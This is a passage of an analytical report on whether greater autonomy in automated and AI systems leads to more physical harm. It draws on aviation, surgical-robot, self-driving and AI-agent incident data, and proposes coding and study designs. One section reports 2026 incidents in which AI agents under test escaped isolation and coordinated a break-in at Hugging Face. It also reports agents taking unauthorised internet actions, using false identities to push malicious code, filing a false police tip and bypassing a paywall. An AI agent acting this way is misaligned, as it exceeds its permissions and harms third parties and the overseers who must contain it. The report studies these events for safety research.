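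MCAS acted without needing the pilots' approval, but they could stop it by switching off the electric motor that moved part of the tail, so they were nominally on the loop. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within a few seconds. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at the same time.

The previous day, another crew had met the same fault. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. This is strong evidence that a human check can prevent deaths, because the aircraft, the software and the faulty sensor were the same on both flights. It also shows that such a check is unreliable when pilots have to work out the problem for themselves.

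Boeing had told airlines how to stop MCAS before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, but the instructions were of little use because the aircraft was flying so fast that they struggled to move the surface by hand. After the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's later changes made MCAS both more reliable and less autonomous. The software now compares two sensors, which makes a false activation less likely. It activates only once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. If Boeing had made MCAS impossible to switch off, the crew flying the day before the first crash could not have saved their flight by switching it off.

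Together, the two crashes killed more than eight times as many people as the robot accidents Layne found for a 26-year period. MCAS had only one narrow function, but its effects were catastrophic because it could move a control surface that determines whether an airliner stays in the air.

### When a person can take over in time

Surgical teams can successfully take over when a robot fails. Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed FDA reports and found 536 events in which a fault made the robot stop and display an error. The surgical team switched to a non-robotic method in 330 of them, and 24 of the 536 reports (4.5%) involved an injury or death. Teams also found 1,019 malfunctions before the operation started.

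When a surgical robot stops, the surgeon has two advantages over the driver of a partly automated car. The surgeon has been controlling the instruments throughout and so knows what was happening. The team also usually has time to decide what to do because the robot is stationary, while a car at 60 miles an hour keeps moving towards any obstacle ahead.

Even so, a surgical handover can go wrong. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the surgeon chose to control the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation took much longer than planned and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues think inadequate training for such faults also played a part.

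Having enough time doesn't guarantee good oversight either, and adding a second reviewer helps little if both trust the machine for the same reason. Hoffmann describes software that a testing company used to detect cheating in English tests for UK immigrants. It flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have made the reviewers suspect the software. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests.

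Some reviewers see a problem but are afraid to act on it. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its developer says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who feared losing their licences relied heavily on the scores, and that some patients with chronic pain suffered more as a result. Despite the harm to patients, most scales would put NarxCare near the bottom for autonomy because a doctor made every decision.

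### Whether risk peaks at partial autonomy

Because of these problems, many people suspect that partly autonomous machines are the most dangerous kind. A person doing a job alone stays involved in it, and a company should remove the supervisor only when a system is very reliable. A partly autonomous machine still makes serious mistakes, and the person supervising it is no longer ready to correct them.

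The following invented numbers show how risk could peak at intermediate levels of autonomy. In this example, a crash happens whenever the system makes a dangerous mistake and nobody corrects it.

| Who is driving | Dangerous mistakes by the system per million miles | Mistakes nobody corrects | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | None | None | 10 |
| System with a distracted supervisor | 100 | 15% | 15 |
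| Same system with an attentive supervisor | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Same system with no supervisor | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Much better system with no supervisor | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Much better system with a very distracted supervisor | 5 | 60% | 3 |

If companies sell the first system with distracted supervisors and the much better one with none, crashes rise from 10 to 15 with the first system and then fall to 5 with the second. Crashes therefore peak with the partly automated car. But removing the supervisor from that car would raise its crash rate from 15 to 100, so the peak is no reason to do so.

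The table also shows that supervisors would have to become very complacent to cancel out a large improvement in the software. If the first system made 20 dangerous mistakes per million miles instead of 100, its supervisor would have to miss more than 75% of them for the crash rate to exceed 15 per million miles. Supervisors probably pay less attention as systems improve, but their attention may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes.

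Removing the supervisor without otherwise changing the machine would make it safer only if the supervisor caused more crashes than they prevented. With the much better system in the table, the very distracted supervisor prevents two crashes per million miles, so removing them would reduce crashes if they also caused three per million miles.

No study found so far shows that physical harm peaks at partial autonomy. Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis shows that people cope worse with failures when they have more automation, but total harm also depends on how often the automation fails. The surgical and industrial records don't include comparisons of the same machine at different levels of autonomy, and nobody knows how many miles people drive with driver assistance switched on. Investigators chose the two cases because people died, so the cases show how supervision can fail but not how often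 it succeeds.

Making supervision work also takes more than telling people to pay attention. Hoffmann notes that explanations often added to help users judge an AI system's output have sometimes made their biases worse. People who knew more about AI relied on it less, but sometimes distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate. In the invented example, a supervisor who missed 7.5% of mistakes instead of 15% would reduce crashes from 15 to 7.5 per million miles, enough to make the partly automated car safer than a person driving alone.

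## Software agents and what their incidents say about physical harm

A software agent pursues a goal over several steps through digital tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. It may work for hours without anyone approving its actions, but it has no body that could hit or crush someone. Agents can therefore help separate the effects of autonomy from those of having a body, which is hard to do with cars and robots. Most of the harm in their best-documented incidents is to data, money or online services.

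### Harm by level of autonomy

*The Agent Incident Registry* compares how often harm occurs at four levels of autonomy. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and in 81 of those (24%) a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, with no known victim.

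The table separates researchers' findings from field events, which are attacks on systems in use and failures that happened without any attacker.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| With realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Field events | 7 | 2 | 52 | 33 |
| With realised harm | 6 (86%) | 2 (100%) | 40 (77%) | 30 (91%) |
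| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 76 | 23 | 117 | 26 |
| With realised harm | 1 (1%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (8%) |

The registry's creators reject the rise from 8% to 54% as evidence that autonomy leads to harm, because the groups contain different kinds of record. Researchers' findings, which hardly ever involve a victim, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Among field events alone, harm is about as common for assistants as for fully autonomous systems, although the seven events with assistants are too few for a precise comparison.

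The overall share of records that involve realised harm also depends on who publishes them. One security-research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Leaving them out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The creators also calculated what the shares would be if every autonomy group had the same mix of record types. The steep rise disappears, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8% and 54% because they cover all 487 records, including 44 of physical machines without generative AI, 43 of which involved realised harm.

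Applying the same method to the 336 records gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Fully autonomous systems still have the highest share, at 32%, but two records account for about six of those percentage points. One of the two is a research demonstration in which code ran on 16 users' machines without their consent. The 28% for approval-gated systems depends entirely on two field events.

This adjustment can't show that autonomy is harmless either. Harm is one reason an event becomes a field record, so holding the type of record constant could remove a real effect of autonomy along with the bias. The creators say the comparison is not a causal adjustment. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, though such a company would gain more from the alarming 54% than from the explanation they give.

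None of these percentages measures physical harm. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. The OECD's monitor classifies this as realised harm to property and communities (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026), so a count of realised harm gives such an outage the same weight as a death.

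The autonomy comparison also leaves out the records where injuries are most likely, so it excludes most direct and mediated injuries. Its 336 records omit the 44 on physical machines without generative AI and 36 in which a person acted on an AI's output. Of those 36, 31 involved realised harm.

### The same failures at low and high autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They rated autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where a user was involved in each contribution the system made, and as high in 242, where the system took the lead while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed.

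A two-level autonomy scale is easier to apply than a four-level one. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa = 0.95). But the high level combines systems that other scales separate. For example, it includes agents that wait for a user to approve their plans, which *The Agent Incident Registry* places near the bottom of its scale. Chatbots are usually rated low because the user takes part in every exchange, but Allmendinger and colleagues would rate a chatbot at the top if its reply harmed that user.

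Wang and colleagues identified 12 types of failure and found all of them at both low and high autonomy. The consequences can still differ within a type. One type covers failures that people notice but have no time to prevent. Its low-autonomy examples include a phone alert that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played, and its high-autonomy examples include the PocketOS deletion.

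Of the 60 incidents of this type, 54 involved highly autonomous systems. This type makes up 22% of all high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences because the incidents aren't a representative sample. The pattern would matter for physical harm if it also held for machines.

People died in both low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents. Among the low-autonomy cases, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after using a Character.AI companion chatbot for ten months. Another chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address, and he died while trying to get there. The high-autonomy cases include the 2016 Tesla crash. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. If the allegations are true, the chatbots needed little autonomy to contribute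 to a death, and the highly autonomous system in the Tesla case was controlling a car.

The study can't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely, because the researchers excluded incidents in which the system caused no failure or harm. They also developed their 12 types from a set with almost twice as many low-autonomy incidents as others, so they were less likely to find a type specific to high autonomy. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so differences between the levels may partly reflect changes in the products and in what journalists covered.

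Their search also missed relevant cases. Of 280 randomly sampled records that it had not picked up, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing types. Wang and colleagues say their incidents mainly concern software, and that evidence on physical consequences will not be available until there are machines with comparable autonomy.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

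In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *The Law of Stop*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Nobody had approved the agents' steps, so they would rank as highly autonomous on most scales.

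Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed real systems without authorisation during research or testing. The three companies blamed test environments that were accidentally connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

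The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

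Some cases were less dramatic. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a Claude model that was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved killing. Another Claude agent got past a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia without being asked to, but did not alter any election data.

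None of the accounts found so far reports a death or an injury in these cases. A false tip to the police could indirectly cause physical harm, for instance if officers used force against the wrong person, but nothing suggests this happened.

There is less evidence about the many incidents that companies haven't described publicly. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Axios, says most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asks about the others. His question is fair, but "real-world harm" also covers damage to data and websites, so the term doesn't imply that anyone was hurt.

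If the AI Incident Database added 1,000 harmless incidents like these as separate entries, the share of Perez's agentic incidents that involve physical harm would fall from 67.5% to about 7%.

### What a record without injuries can predict

Suppose a software agent controls a laboratory robot for 300 runs and nobody gets hurt. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of causing an injury, the probability of 300 safe runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With an injury rate of 1%, this is about 4.9%. A higher rate would make 300 safe runs even less likely, so 1% is roughly the highest injury rate consistent with the record at the 95% confidence level.

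The "rule of three" puts the upper limit on an event's rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent trials without the event. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small. A laboratory would need three million runs without an injury to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The limit is an upper bound on the injury rate, not an estimate of it. If the laboratory did 10,000 runs a year, a rate of 1% would mean 100 injuries a year, but the same clean record is also consistent with none. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal discussion of the point that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

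Researchers can easily mistake an artifact of a small sample for a real effect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on AI models whose tools sometimes failed at random. At the three lowest failure rates, the tools never failed because there were too few trials. A graph of the combined results would have appeared to show the sharp change in the models' behaviour that the original hypothesis predicted.

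Even a very low upper limit on the probability of harm may not be reassuring if the possible harm is large enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) examines arguments that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. One analysis put the probability below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. With about six billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit would have meant an expected 120 deaths. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero and that any such limit depends on theoretical assumptions.

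#### When the systems or their uses change

The rule of three assumes that future trials resemble past ones, but that assumption can fail quickly. In AISI's test of seven models, 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. A clean record for an older model would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaved.

The runs must also be independent. Copies of the same model can share a weakness, and in the Hugging Face attack the agents helped one another. A test with 1,200 agents that can communicate may therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial. Hundreds of agents may also fail together, so the harm could be much greater than the failure rate per agent would suggest.

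Above all, past runs count as evidence about injuries only if someone could have been injured. An agent that can only edit files could finish a million tasks without hurting anyone directly, and this would reveal almost nothing about the same agent in control of a robot arm. The chance that a run injures someone can be divided into three parts:

Chance of injury = chance that the agent exceeds its limits × chance that it then affects physical equipment × chance that this injures someone

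The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the first part. The second has been close to zero for most software agents because they had no physical equipment to control. Suppose an agent exceeds its limits in 1% of runs, and a company then connects it to laboratory machinery. If one in ten of those failures affects the machinery and one in twenty of these injures someone, the agent will cause an injury about once every 20,000 runs. These numbers are invented, but they show how injuries could rise from zero without the agent becoming more autonomous or less reliable. (They also leave out injuries the agent could cause while staying within its limits.)

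Deliberate or large-scale catastrophes are harder still to predict from past incidents, because an incident database can't supply a rate for a type of event it has never recorded. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon. Its mathematical framework treats catastrophic events as occurring at a constant underlying rate, but it also says that researchers must first identify what could happen, and that anticipating every plausible route to disaster is difficult.

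### Reassurance and warning

On an optimistic reading, most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, and people dealt with them before anyone got hurt. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so 10 failures in 122 runs does not show the failure rate of products on sale.

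The large number of incidents may partly reflect how much testing laboratories do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that they run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low failure rate can still produce tens of thousands of incidents. It also reports that some OpenAI staff consider the Hugging Face attack a one-off. In another case, an Anthropic model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said it needed more testing before drawing firm conclusions.

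Studying past failures can also make later systems safer. According to the AI Incident Database, the aviation industry owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents. On this view, AI companies can learn from a break-in without anyone having been injured. But they can learn from one another's failures only if they disclose enough detail, which public reports often lack.

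On a pessimistic reading, the agents' behaviour matters more than the damage so far. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

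People who hold this view expect agents to gain more influence over the physical world. Perez writes that language models' failures increasingly occur in physical settings as developers combine the models with sensors and machinery. Perez adds that people should treat failure in such complex, tightly connected systems as normal. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) says organisations are already integrating agents into "mission-critical environments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says that losses of control have so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily happen elsewhere, such as in financial markets.

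The 2026 incidents are good evidence that highly autonomous agents sometimes exceed their limits, including in ways their developers didn't expect. They are weak evidence about whether such agents are likely to injure people, because the agents involved had few ways to hurt anyone. The lack of injuries would be more reassuring if the agents had been controlling dangerous equipment. Breaking into a computer system also doesn't show that an agent could get past a physical safeguard, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power.

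## How a study should define autonomy and test the claim

Most autonomy scales would give the same high grade to a driverless taxi and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although only the taxi can run someone over. A single score can't show whether people got hurt because nobody was in control or because the machine was heavy. A study of physical harm should grade the specific act that led to the event by how far it took effect without a person approving it or being able to stop it, and should record the facts behind that grade separately.

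### A coding sheet with separate fields

An editor first marks the act to grade, such as a pump giving a dose. If the failure was an omission, such as brakes that never came on, the editor marks the last moment when the missing act would have prevented the harm. A coder then fills in five fields.

| Field | What the coder records | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system, a person who approves each act, or a person who acts on the system's advice | Calling a skilful system autonomous when someone approved everything it did |
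| Who can intervene, and how quickly | Anyone who could stop the act, and the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when stopping it would help | Counting a supervisor who had half a second as a safeguard |
| Unreviewed steps | The number of consequential acts since a person last checked the system | Giving one automatic braking event the same grade as a whole night of automatic dosing |
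| Physical reach | What the system could move, heat or inject, and who was within range | Mistaking the danger of a heavy machine for the danger of autonomy |
| State at the time | The mode the system was in, and whether any supervisor was watching | Counting the failures of badly supervised cars as failures of unsupervised ones |

The sheet records physical reach separately from autonomy so that researchers can compare systems that could do similar damage. The coder should also note whether the person who could intervene was the one at risk. Researchers can then analyse the data with and without counting a distressed chatbot user as a safeguard.

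Sidhu and colleagues propose that people who report incidents mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Coders should do the same, because news reports rarely give enough detail to work out how many seconds a supervisor had.

Combining the fields into one score would bring back the original problem. Srivastava and Sah score automation on authority to decide, difficulty of override and slowness of detection, then take the highest of the three scores. Suppose a nurse approves every dose from one pump, but the hospital takes weeks to discover errors, so the pump scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. A second pump sets its own doses, but anyone can stop it and its errors show up at once, so it scores 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second pump is more automated if we take the highest score (1 compared with 0.9), but the first is more automated if we take the average (0.5 compared with 0.4), which Srivastava and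 Sah mention as an alternative.

#### Grading without knowing the outcome

Coders should grade autonomy without knowing whether anyone was hurt, so that knowing the outcome can't influence the grade. An editor can remove descriptions of injuries from the reports before the coders see them, and a different coder can rate the injuries from a version that leaves out who was in control.

Some clues about injuries will still reach the autonomy coders. For example, a long newspaper article suggests that the incident was serious. Researchers can measure the problem by asking the coders to guess whether each incident injured someone. The blinding has failed if they guess correctly much more often than they would by chance.

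Severity should depend only on what happened to the people involved. A broken leg is equally severe whether or not someone could have stopped the robot. If a severity scale added a point for lack of oversight, systems with more autonomy would get higher severity scores by definition.

#### The sheet for one robotaxi collision

The 2023 Cruise crash needs two entries, because hitting the pedestrian and then dragging her were separate acts by the driverless car.

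| Field | Collision | Dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The car | The car |
| Who can intervene, and how quickly | Nobody in time (estimated) | Possibly remote staff, time unknown |
| Unreviewed steps | Unknown | Unknown, but at least one more than at the collision |
| Physical reach | A car's steering, brakes and motor, with a pedestrian in its path | The same controls, with the pedestrian caught by the car |
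| State at the time | Driving itself, nobody in the driver's seat | Driving itself, nobody in the driver's seat |

The most important unknown is whether remote staff could have stopped the car within seconds. Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, but that isn't enough to tell. If someone could have stopped it, a human may have been on the loop during the dragging but not during the collision. The coder who rates the injuries has a harder job, because a human-driven car hit the pedestrian first and caused some of them.

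### How many incidents, and how much agreement

Srivastava and Sah say a credible test of their prediction would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them with low automation. They say this would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference at the usual 5% significance level. They want experts in each field, rather than keyword searches, to grade automation, with agreement between raters above a kappa of 0.75. They also want data on severity and exposure.

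Seventy-five incidents may be too few for a study of physical harm. The 90% figure depends on how common harm is, which Srivastava and Sah don't specify. If 2% of low-automation incidents involved an injury, a sample of 75 would contain one or two injury cases on average, and none 22% of the time. Such a study would have little chance of distinguishing a 2% injury rate from a 6% rate.

Controlling for sector leaves even fewer incidents to compare. Srivastava and Sah want incidents from finance, healthcare, transport, content moderation and critical infrastructure. If 75 incidents were spread evenly, each sector would have 15, and those in finance and content moderation would rarely involve a direct injury. A study of physical harm would do better to collect all its incidents from a few sectors where machines can hurt people.

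The study would also need to count the failures that people caught. Srivastava and Sah suggest finding these in the internal records of organisations that use the systems.

#### What a kappa of 0.75 requires

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each grade 50 of 100 incidents as highly autonomous. They would agree on about 50 of the 100 by chance. If they agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.76, which just meets the requirement.

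If each coder grades only 10 of the 100 as highly autonomous, they would agree on 82 by chance, so agreeing on 88 gives a kappa of only 0.33. They would have to agree on 96 to reach 0.75. About 10% of the incidents in Perez's data were agentic, so coders would need nearly perfect agreement there too.

Wang and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.95 with two levels of autonomy, so the requirement is realistic for a simple scale. Perez's two models had an agreement of only 0.46 on what stopped the system, and they agreed less often on autonomy. Allmendinger and colleagues report 0.92 between their main model and a human coder, but that figure is for other labels. Researchers using the coding sheet should calculate kappa for each field, because strong agreement on who decided could hide weak agreement on how much time a supervisor had.

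Wang and colleagues meet all three of Srivastava and Sah's numerical requirements, with 695 incidents, 453 of them low in autonomy, but they lack exposure data.

Contrary to what Srivastava and Sah write, the AI Incident Database has a field for autonomy, but filling it in is optional in practice. By 2024, coders had graded 214 incidents under CSET's harm taxonomy, fewer than half of the 500 a study would need.

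### Designs that could isolate the effect of autonomy

Even a large, well-coded sample shows only whether autonomy and injury are correlated. To find out whether autonomy causes injuries, researchers need cases that differ in their level of autonomy but are otherwise similar.

The simplest design is a matched comparison. For example, researchers could find hospital wards that use the same infusion pump on similar patients, where some wards have nurses confirm each dose and others let the pump adjust it alone. They would then compare overdoses per thousand days of treatment. The main threat to this design is an unmeasured difference between the wards. If hospitals use the automatic mode where they are short of nurses, patients on those wards may come to more harm because of the shortage.

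A study can compare crash rates before and after a change in the law. Suppose Nevada started to require a safety driver in self-driving lorries and Arizona didn't, and injury crashes then fell from 3 to 2 per million miles in Nevada and from 3.5 to 3 in Arizona. Subtracting Arizona's fall of 0.5 from Nevada's fall of 1 suggests that the rule prevented 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Srivastava and Sah recommend this method, called difference-in-differences, for places that introduce such rules at different times.

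The comparison works only if crashes in both states would have followed the same trend without the rule. If companies responded by moving their hardest routes to Arizona, crashes would fall in Nevada and rise in Arizona even if safety drivers prevented no crashes.

A study can also use a threshold that triggers human review. If a hospital requires a pharmacist to approve any automated dose above 10 milligrams, doses of 9.9 and 10.1 milligrams are almost the same except for the review. More overdoses just below the limit than just above it would suggest that the review prevents harm. The main problem is that people may choose which side of the limit to be on. A doctor in a hurry, for instance, might set the dose at 9.9 milligrams to avoid the wait. An unusually large number of doses just under the limit would reveal this. The result also may not apply to doses far from the limit, where a pharmacist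 might catch more errors or fewer.

Srivastava and Sah suggest that the EU AI Act's oversight requirements could also serve as a threshold. That seems less promising, because the Act mostly classifies systems by purpose, which doesn't place systems such as medical devices and hiring tools on a scale where some fall just above a threshold and others just below it.

Running the same machine at two levels of autonomy comes closest to testing the causal claim. For example, a robotaxi company could randomly choose each morning which of its cars get a supervising driver, then send all of them on the same routes. It should do this only with cars that already have permission to drive alone. Random assignment matters because companies otherwise tend to put supervisors in the cars they trust least.

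The main problem with this experiment is that injuries are rare. If supervisors halved Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the company would need to drive nearly 100 million miles in each mode for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Counting hard braking or minor collisions would give an answer sooner, but researchers would have to assume that injuries follow the same pattern.

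Srivastava and Sah also propose looking for an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes autonomy and affects injuries only through that change. For example, a shortage of operators might force a company to let its delivery robots work alone. Such events are hard to find. The same shortage could affect injuries another way, by leaving the company with too few people to maintain the robots.

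### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Any comparison without random assignment could miss a confounder. Srivastava and Sah recommend the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017 and which shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio RR, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If autonomous pumps overdose three times as many patients as nurse-approved ones, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 5.4 times as common with autonomous pumps and made overdoses 5.4 times as likely.

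The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can inflate a risk ratio. If the confounder is *a* times as common in the autonomous group and makes harm *b* times as likely, it can produce a ratio of at most *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, both must be 5.4 for this limit to reach 3. Srivastava and Sah write that the confounder must raise both probabilities by at least the E-value. That is slightly too strict, because *a* = 9 and *b* = 4 also give a limit of 3 (36 ÷ 12), even though *b* is below 5.4.

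An E-value of 5.4 would be fairly reassuring for similar wards in similar hospitals, where staffing is unlikely to differ that much. It is much less reassuring when a study compares different technologies. In the invented set of 1,000 incidents used earlier to show Simpson's paradox, the share with physical harm was 4.5 times as high for autonomous systems, which gives an E-value of about 8.5. Controlling for technology still reversed the result, because machines were 27 times as common among the autonomous incidents and incidents with machines were about seven times as likely to involve physical harm.

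The E-value doesn't account for chance, so if the ratio of 3 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5, researchers should also calculate the E-value for 1.2, which is only about 1.7. The E-value also doesn't account for wrongly graded autonomy or incidents missing from the record.

To account for missing incidents, Srivastava and Sah point to the economist Charles Manski's method of calculating the best and worst cases. Suppose 30% of recorded incidents with autonomous systems involve an injury, compared with 10% for supervised systems.

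| Incidents missing from each group | True share, autonomous | True share, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% to 37% | 9% to 19% |
| 50% | 15% to 65% | 5% to 55% |

The lower figure in each range assumes that none of the missing incidents involved an injury, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did. Once more than a sixth of incidents are missing, the ranges overlap and the supervised systems could have the higher share. AI incident databases almost certainly miss far more than a sixth, so researchers who use them need evidence about which incidents go unrecorded.

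### What companies have to report

Mandatory reports could supply much of the missing data, but the main European and American rules weren't designed to compare levels of autonomy.

The current text of *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

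The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) asks about the type of harm, the product and its software version, the number of users affected, and whether a professional was operating the system. It has no field for the system's autonomy or how much people use it. The number of users affected doesn't measure exposure, because it is three whether the system injured three patients out of ten or out of ten million.

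The omission of autonomy is surprising because the Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, refers to "varying levels of autonomy". Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's proposed reporting framework also covers autonomy. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of the reports is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early. With this form, authorities could notice that one product keeps injuring people, but they couldn't tell whether removing human approval has made injuries more frequent.

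Article 73 also leaves out many physical harms. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the article requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the separate rules for medical devices, so a researcher would have to combine two sets of records.

Providers don't have to publish these reports, but publishing them might prevent some harm as well as help researchers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that US mines had fewer injuries after a law required their operators to include safety records in their disclosures to investors.

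NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the US crash-reporting order, collects more information about autonomy because companies must distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. But it classifies a prototype by the system it is meant to become, whether or not a safety operator is present. A supervised test car therefore falls into the same category as a driverless robotaxi, and researchers must rely on the form's inconsistent entries about who was operating the car to tell them apart.

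A similar problem is that the order covers a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 800 metres in that time, so a person may have been driving at impact. The order also counts a system as "engaged" if someone tried and failed to switch it on. This broad definition makes sense for finding defects, but a coder needs to know who was in control when the harm happened.

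Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of the crash and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Without the description, a coder might have to leave most of the coding sheet blank. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of crashes on public roads should rarely be confidential.

Consumer Reports also gives examples of a carmaker learning about crashes late. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks afterward, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants any company that can receive data from its cars to be required to find and report their crashes.

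Companies may eventually have to report mileage too. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Honigman, quotes the agency as considering a requirement to report fleet numbers and vehicle miles travelled. Total mileage would be enough for a fleet that always drives itself, but not for cars with driver assistance, which people often drive with the system switched off. Companies would need to report miles in each mode, preferably separating motorways from city streets.

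Regulators should add the coding sheet's fields to their incident forms. They should also require every operator to report regularly how many miles, hours or operations its systems completed in each mode. Separate reports are needed because a company whose machines never hurt anyone would never have to fill in an incident form.
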